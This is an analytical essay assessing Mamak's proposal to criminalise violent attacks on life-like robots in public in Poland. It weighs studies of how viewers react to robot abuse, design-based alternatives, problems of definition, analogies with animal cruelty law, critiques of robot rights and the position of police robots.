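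The 2025 study by Yang and colleagues measured discomfort. Each of 201 participants watched one of three videos, about 35 seconds long, showing abuse of a spider-like robot, a two-legged robot or a humanoid robot made by Unitree. Participants reported their anger and guilt, and software analyzed their facial expressions through a webcam. Average anger was 3.04 for the spider-like robot, 4.19 for the two-legged robot and 4.12 for the humanoid.

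The researchers attribute the difference to how human the robots seemed, but the videos also showed different acts. In one, somebody methodically broke off the spider's legs, while in the others people kicked and shoved the robots and laughed at them. The laughter may have made participants angrier, which would fit the idea that people are reacting to bullies. The paper also describes the Unitree robot sometimes as humanoid and sometimes as four-legged, so it is hard to be sure what participants were responding to.

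Mamak's proposed ban on violence against "life-like" robots would seem to cover the spider robot, since it is shaped like an animal. Yet the spider provoked the least anger, and the most common view among those who watched the video was that property law was enough. If those viewers are typical, Mamak's test covers some robots whose mistreatment would not upset many people.

The 2026 paper appears to use the same 201 participants, since their number and average age match. It comes closest to measuring support for a law, because Yang and colleagues asked whether society should have rules or laws to protect robots. They also divided participants by how much weight they gave to care and fairness compared with loyalty, authority and purity, and called those who gave care and fairness more weight "more progressive". Among the 68 less progressive participants who had watched the two-legged or humanoid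 robot, roughly 40% supported some form of protection and 60% opposed it. The paper doesn't report these percentages for the other groups.

More progressive participants who saw the same robots had the strongest reactions. One wrote in capital letters about how angry the treatment made them. But this group tended to support legal protection only under certain conditions, such as robots becoming sentient or joining households as family members. This is a problem for Mamak because the people who were most upset did not generally conclude that the law should act now. However, "protection" is a vague word, and he might get a different answer if he asked about a small fine for attacks in public.

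*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, a 2025 survey of AI researchers and the public, reports that about 57% of the researchers and 48% of American adults agreed that an AI system should have legal protection from harm and mistreatment if people were confident that it had subjective experience. This finding is of limited use here because the robots Mamak has in mind have no experience at all. If fewer than half of adults would protect a machine that they were confident could feel, he cannot assume that most would protect one without feelings. He could fairly reply that his ban is meant to protect passers-by, whom the question did not mention.

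None of these studies included a question about whether a person who attacks a robot in public should be punished, or observations of people who came across an attack in the street. The participants were mostly from the United States or other English-speaking countries, whereas Mamak's draft is for Poland. In a useful survey, researchers would show Poles a video of a public attack, ask whether the attacker should be fined, and check whether the answers change when the attack happens in a home.

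### When sympathy for robots endangers people

Mamak shares part of his critics' worry about anthropomorphism. In *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*, he discusses an experiment in which Nijssen and colleagues asked people whether they would sacrifice one individual, either a human, a human-like robot or a machine-like robot, to save a group of humans. Participants were less willing to sacrifice a robot when they attributed feelings to it.

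Hesitation of this kind could be a crime in Poland. Article 162 of the Criminal Code allows up to three years in prison for failing to help a person in immediate danger of death or serious injury. The law excuses a witness who would have to put himself or another person in serious danger to help, but danger to a robot is no excuse. Mamak compares the robot to an expensive coat, which a witness must use to put out the flames on a burning person even if the fire ruins it.

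A witness who mistakes the robot for a human might commit no crime, because he would lack the necessary intent, but the person in danger could still die. Mamak therefore makes two recommendations about design:

- People should be able to tell a humanoid robot from a human at a glance, perhaps by a light or an object on its head.
- Robots should signal to other machines, such as self-driving cars, that they are not human.

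He would allow exceptions to the marking rule for robots that stay in private settings, such as sex robots.

These measures, such as a light on the robot's head, deal with mistaken identity. They would do little for a witness who knows he is looking at a robot and still cannot bring himself to destroy it. Mamak himself holds, in his reply about education, that people feel for robots even when they know what they are.

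A critic could add that the proposed ban would increase the hesitation by teaching people never to hit a life-like robot. The risk is probably small, because a court would be unlikely to punish someone who smashed a robot to save a life. But the draft provision does not mention emergencies, and an explicit exception would do no harm.

Mamak goes further in *Military robots should not look like a humans* (Mamak and Kowalczewska, 2023), which argues that armies should not use human-shaped robots at all. If some soldiers are human-like robots, an attacker firing from a distance may mistake a person for a machine and kill them. Someone who deliberately shot a civilian could also claim to have made this mistake. Soldiers have already held funerals for robots, and they might become attached enough to risk their lives to rescue one or refuse to leave one behind.

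Mamak and Kowalczewska think that removing the human shape would almost eliminate the danger of mistaken identity but only reduce the danger of attachment, because soldiers also grow attached to robots that look nothing like people. They do not extend the recommendation to all robots, arguing that companion and sex robots have uses that depend on looking human.

### Changing the robots instead of the law

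If life-like robots cause the distress, manufacturers could stop making them. For people who accept the Kantian argument for robot rights, Flattery proposes the principle that designers should, other things being equal, minimise the appearance of sentience in robots that people will interact with. Laws protecting life-like robots would manage a risk that people had created by building them, and he thinks avoiding the risk would be safer and less divisive. He accepts exceptions where a life-like robot does enough good, for instance in healthcare.

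Flattery is concerned that mistreating robots may make people treat each other worse. Mamak's ban does not assume this, but the same reasoning applies to the distress people feel when they see robots mistreated. A town could spare its residents the sight of people beating robot dogs by buying box-shaped delivery robots instead.

The principle also requires more than Mamak's marking rule. Flattery points out that a robot with visible circuits would satisfy those who only want robots to be recognizable as machines, but could still trigger sympathy if it moved and cried out like an animal. The same is true of a human-like robot with a light on its head.

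Bryson has made a general call to avoid human-like design, but Mamak rejects it as unrealistic. He thinks the desire to build robots in the human image is too strong for a ban to stop, and that such robots have real benefits. People can use knives to commit crimes, he says, but nobody wants to ban making them.

This reply is less convincing when applied to the ban than to robots in general. His main examples of useful human-like robots are companions and sex robots, which people mostly use at home, where the ban would not apply. He already accepts that safety can justify limits on how a robot looks in public places, where the ban would apply. A rule about design could therefore achieve much of the ban's purpose without affecting the robots he most wants to keep.

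Redesigning robots could not solve the whole problem. Some people will take their companion robots for walks, and legs are useful in streets and buildings made for humans. The two-legged robot in the 2025 study had a limited face but provoked as much anger as the humanoid, so removing human features from the face might not be enough. Companies may also have a reason to add human-like features. Yang and colleagues advise designers to do this for robots that work where abuse is likely, because people are more willing to protect robots with such features. That might prevent some attacks, but it would make the remaining ones more upsetting to watch.

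A design rule is not obviously milder than Mamak's ban. It would restrict every manufacturer and every buyer who wants a life-like robot in public, while the ban would restrict only people who want to attack one. A legislature could reasonably prefer the ban for that reason, if attacks on life-like robots were common enough to need a law.

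## Whether such a law is needed now and whom it would serve

Mamak describes attacks on robots but does not estimate how common they are, and his examples show little need for a new law. Property law already covered the destruction of hitchBOT, the ban would not cover the K5, and people saw the kicks at Boston Dynamics robots on screens, which his proposal leaves out. A clearer case came in 2023, after his article, when the young woman in Brisbane kicked Stampy, the robot dog. The ban would mainly extend the law to attacks like hers, which may do no serious damage.

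### Acting before there is agreement

Mamak thinks a legislature could pass the ban immediately. Yet in the same article he writes that more research is needed before any legal decision, for example into what limits people would accept on how they treat robots. The two statements are compatible if "immediately" means only that there is no legal or philosophical obstacle. In that case, he still hasn't shown that anyone needs the ban now, only that it is possible.

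Brożek and Jakubiec's warning about laws that never work in practice is a weak objection to the ban. A court would judge a human attacker's intentions, as it does in other cases, so nobody would have to explain behaviour in an unfamiliar way.

A law can also have no effect because nobody enforces it. The offence Mamak proposes may leave no damage and no injured victim, so the police would depend on witnesses who were upset enough to report it. The same is true of swearing in the street. This suggests that there would be few cases, but it does not prove that the ban would fail.

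Other Polish proposals are easier to criticize as premature. In *Wybrane zagadnienia z zakresu usankcjonowania odpowiedzialności karnej autonomicznych robotów*, Jankowska-Prochot (2025) calls for a separate statute that would make autonomous robots criminally liable. She reports that some scholars dismiss this as unjustified futurology because not every new technology requires criminal law. She disagrees, but concedes that the change may seem somewhat premature. Mamak proposes a much smaller change, since his ban requires no new kind of offender or theory of guilt, but he still has to show that this technology requires criminal law.

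Some American legislators have made rules for robots in public places without settling what robots are. FindLaw's *Should Sidewalk Robots Have Legal Rights as Pedestrians?* cites a count of 12 states with such laws, which typically let delivery robots travel as pedestrians. In Virginia, a delivery robot on a pavement or crossing has the rights and responsibilities of a pedestrian. This supports Mamak's view that lawmakers can avoid the question of moral status. But those lawmakers had to decide whether the machines could use the pavement at all, which is more urgent than whether to ban harmless kicks.

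Private organisations can act sooner than legislatures. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its Claude models (Business Standard, *Can AI 'feel' pain?*). The ban covers only extreme cases, not ordinary frustration, dark creative themes or research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Butlin and colleagues, 2024) had urged companies to prepare policies under such uncertainty, arguing that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be moral patients in the near future.

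Unlike Mamak's ban, Anthropic's rule covers models without bodies, largely in private conversations, and rests on the possibility that they matter for their own sake. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's work on AI, argues that AI systems are not conscious. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings...* (December 2026), he has also called protecting their welfare "very dangerous" because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. The objection about control does not apply to Mamak's ban, which does not require anyone to teach robots anything.

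The comparison does suggest an alternative to criminal law. A shopping centre or railway company could forbid people to mistreat robots on its premises and ask anyone who did so to leave. Such rules would not cover an ordinary street, but a legislature could use them to find out whether the problem was common before creating an offence.

### A small fine and an uncertain definition

Mamak considers the objection that his proposal is overcriminalisation. One worry he cites is that excessive criminal law puts too many people in prison. He has a good answer to it if legislators limit the penalty to a reprimand or a fine and do not copy the detention in Article 140.

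Overcriminalisation affects policing as well as imprisonment. Each new petty offence gives the police another reason to stop people, and officers have some choice about whom to stop. Judging by the cases in California and Brisbane, they would often stop people who were drunk or on a night out.

Mamak also argues that anyone who rejects his ban on principle would have to question existing laws on public indecency. An opponent of legal moralism can accept this and reject those laws too. Someone who wants to keep them can reply that public nakedness upsets more people, or upsets them more, than kicking a robot does. Mamak's argument therefore has force only for people who support the existing laws and think the two kinds of distress are similar.

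The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whose remark about viciousness Mamak quotes, accepts in his Monash Lens article on kicking robot dogs that other people's distress gives him some reason not to kick one. He does not think the reason is very powerful, since anything he does may upset some people, even when it is clearly right. He is discussing morality and does not mention Mamak's ban, but a state needs a stronger reason to fine people than a person needs to refrain from kicking a robot. Mamak could answer that the law should respond only to widespread distress, as the Polish Supreme Court's definition of an indecent act requires, but he would then need better evidence that the distress is widespread.

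The ban's wording is a separate problem, because people must be able to tell what it forbids. Mamak acknowledged in 2022 that experts disagree on what a robot is, that the meaning changes with technology, and that science fiction shaped the idea before engineers did. In *Robot kingdom* (2025), Mamak, Kokkonen and colleagues returned to the difficulty of defining the term. In his draft provision, Mamak tries to avoid the problem by relying on appearance.

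This works only in part. "Life-like" limits which robots the law protects but does not define a robot. A switched-off humanoid robot may look much like a shop mannequin. If appearance alone decides, a man who punches a mannequin in the street may be committing the offence. Otherwise, the court has to ask what is inside, which is the kind of inquiry Mamak wanted to avoid. "Violently" is also unclear. An engineer who shoves a robot dog in a car park to test its balance is neither an artist nor a vandal, and the draft does not make clear whether she commits the offence.

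Jankowska-Prochot thinks the everyday meaning of "robot" is too vague for Polish criminal law, which requires legislators to define offences precisely. Her definition would depend on autonomy and the ability to learn, adapt and interact with people. It would exclude robot vacuum cleaners and smart washing machines.

She is writing about robots as offenders, and her definition would not suit Mamak's offence well, because passers-by cannot see whether a robot dog is learning or being steered by remote control, and they may be equally upset either way. But she also holds that a definition should reflect the robot's role in the offence. In Mamak's offence the robot is something that people see, so appearance is a reasonable test. Her demand for precision is still a fair objection to the draft, which defines neither "robot" nor "life-like".

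American drafters have had similar trouble, although their bills concern security risks from robots, not violence against them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *nobody knows what a robot is* cites a proposal that would leave courts to decide whether a machine resembles "a human silhouette". It also cites the GUARD Act of 2026, a bill that covers robots that move on two or four limbs.

A test based on counting limbs would be clear, but it would exclude the stick-insect robot in Darling's example. Mamak's "life-like" wording matches people's sympathies more closely but is harder to apply. A legislature could keep that wording and make it easier to apply by adding a short definition of a robot and a list of typical examples, such as humanoids and robot dogs. Some borderline cases would remain, as they do under indecency laws.

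### The alternative of animal cruelty law

In *The Almost People*, a doctoral thesis in law at Maynooth University in Ireland, Ozturk (2022) cites Mamak but proposes a broader law. Ozturk would extend animal cruelty offences to cover abusive and violent behaviour towards social robots. The purpose would be to protect society's interests, since robots have none of their own.

Ozturk compares German, Italian and Irish law and concludes that animals receive more protection the more they look like humans or express pain as humans do. If the law protects animals because they resemble humans, it could also protect robots, even though robots cannot suffer.

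The laws Ozturk describes do not fit this explanation well. German law forbids inflicting pain, suffering or harm on an animal without reasonable cause, and protects octopuses and crabs, which look nothing like people. Irish law protects animals that people keep or control, so it can cover even a pet spider. Sympathy may help explain why legislators care more about apes than insects, but suffering still matters under these laws.

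Ozturk also relies on the British judge Patrick Devlin's version of legal moralism. Devlin held that shared morality keeps a society together, so society may use the law to defend that morality. In Ozturk's account, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that the criminal law may enforce moral values only where there is a close and imminent threat of harm.

Ozturk hopes to show that allowing people to abuse robots makes society less sensitive to violence against humans, but admits that no research decisively shows this. The thesis cites figures from Chicago, where 65% of people arrested for cruelty to animals were later arrested for violence against another person. Sweeney's objection to Darling applies here too, since violent people may simply harm both animals and humans.

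Mamak's ban is easier to defend as an early step, because it does not depend on this evidence. Ozturk's model would also restrict what people do with their own robots in private, and that needs stronger evidence than the thesis offers.

### Robot rights as a distraction

Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, argue that robots are not the kind of thing that could have rights, and that debating such rights distracts from the harm AI systems already do to people. They point to biased software in hiring and policing, badly paid workers who label data for AI companies, and Roomba vacuum cleaners that collect data about people's homes.

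Birhane and van Dijk give the example of Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user who described in 2019 how a Starship delivery robot had trapped her on the road by blocking the ramp to the pavement. They write that asking about the robot's right to be there is "like protecting the gun instead of the victim".

Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, compare robot rights to the rights of corporations, which in their view have undermined workers, consumers and voters. They fear that companies could escape responsibility by programming their machines to claim a right to be left alone by the state. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) makes a similar comparison, arguing that the rich have used corporate personhood to gain privileges and avoid accountability.

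These critics attack robot rights in general, and much of what they say does not apply to Mamak's ban. The ban gives robots no rights or legal personality, and a company could not use it to avoid paying for harm its robot caused.

Birhane and van Dijk do not rule out a law like Mamak's. They compare abused robots to the actor in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, who pretended to suffer while participants believed that they were hurting him. Nobody wrongs the robot, just as nobody wronged the actor. But Birhane and van Dijk accept that society may have reasons to reject practices such as treating robots as slaves, because of their effects on people. Mamak gives a different reason for a ban, but his also concerns people.

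The point about attention has some force. A legislature that wanted to make streets better for people could start by keeping robots from blocking wheelchair ramps, which matters more than sparing passers-by an unpleasant sight. But it could do both, since creating a petty offence need not take much of its time.

Birhane and colleagues ask supporters of robot rights what a decision about rights would mean for the people who own robots, profit from them and are affected by them. This question is harder for Mamak to avoid. His ban would give passers-by some peace of mind. It would also benefit the companies and public bodies that put life-like robots in the street, because the state would punish hostile acts that did their machines no damage.

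That benefit is modest, since property law already covers the attacks that cost owners most. It would also depend on a robot's design, so a security firm would get extra protection for a patrol robot shaped like a dog but not for a K5. The ban would therefore give companies a small reason to build robots that people find upsetting to see attacked.

### Security robots, police robots and protest

Sparrow's suggestion that hostility to robots may be a sign of healthy democracy is most persuasive for machines that watch or police people. He thinks violence towards a robot matters because of the attitude it expresses. Someone who laughed while beating a robot made to look like a former partner, he says, would reveal something about how they feel about that person. He ends his Monash Lens article by suggesting that thinking about character might be a reason to give military and police robots in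 public streets "the boot".

Virtue ethics, one of the four approaches Mamak considers, could therefore support kicking a robot in some cases that his ban would punish. His draft does not distinguish between someone who kicks a robot because they enjoy cruelty and someone who does it because they object to surveillance.

The ban would still let people march, shout or hold up signs against robots, and property law already forbids them to smash one. The ban would newly forbid hitting a robot without doing real damage, which is among the mildest forms of physical protest. Mamak could reply that people may not slap a police officer to make a political point either, but an officer, unlike a robot, feels pain when slapped.

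Mamak also proposes special protection for police robots on duty, because he treats an attack on one as an indirect attack on the state. Unlike the public ban, this protection does not depend on whether the robot looks alive.

The case for such a law is good when an attack endangers people. Disabling a robot during a bomb search may put lives at risk, and the robot's price is a poor measure of how serious that is. The case is weaker for a harmless kick at a robot on an ordinary patrol. Speed cameras also do police work, but few people would call kicking one an attack on the state. Mamak's comparison with police officers works only if a patrol robot is more like an officer than a camera.

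Mamak could answer part of the objection by exempting protest, as he already exempts art. Courts would then have to distinguish protesters from people who kicked a robot for fun and thought of a political reason afterwards. A simpler option would be to exclude police and security robots from the public ban and punish serious interference with their work separately. Clear markings would let people recognise these robots at a glance, so the exception would not bring back the problem Mamak found in Darling's definition.
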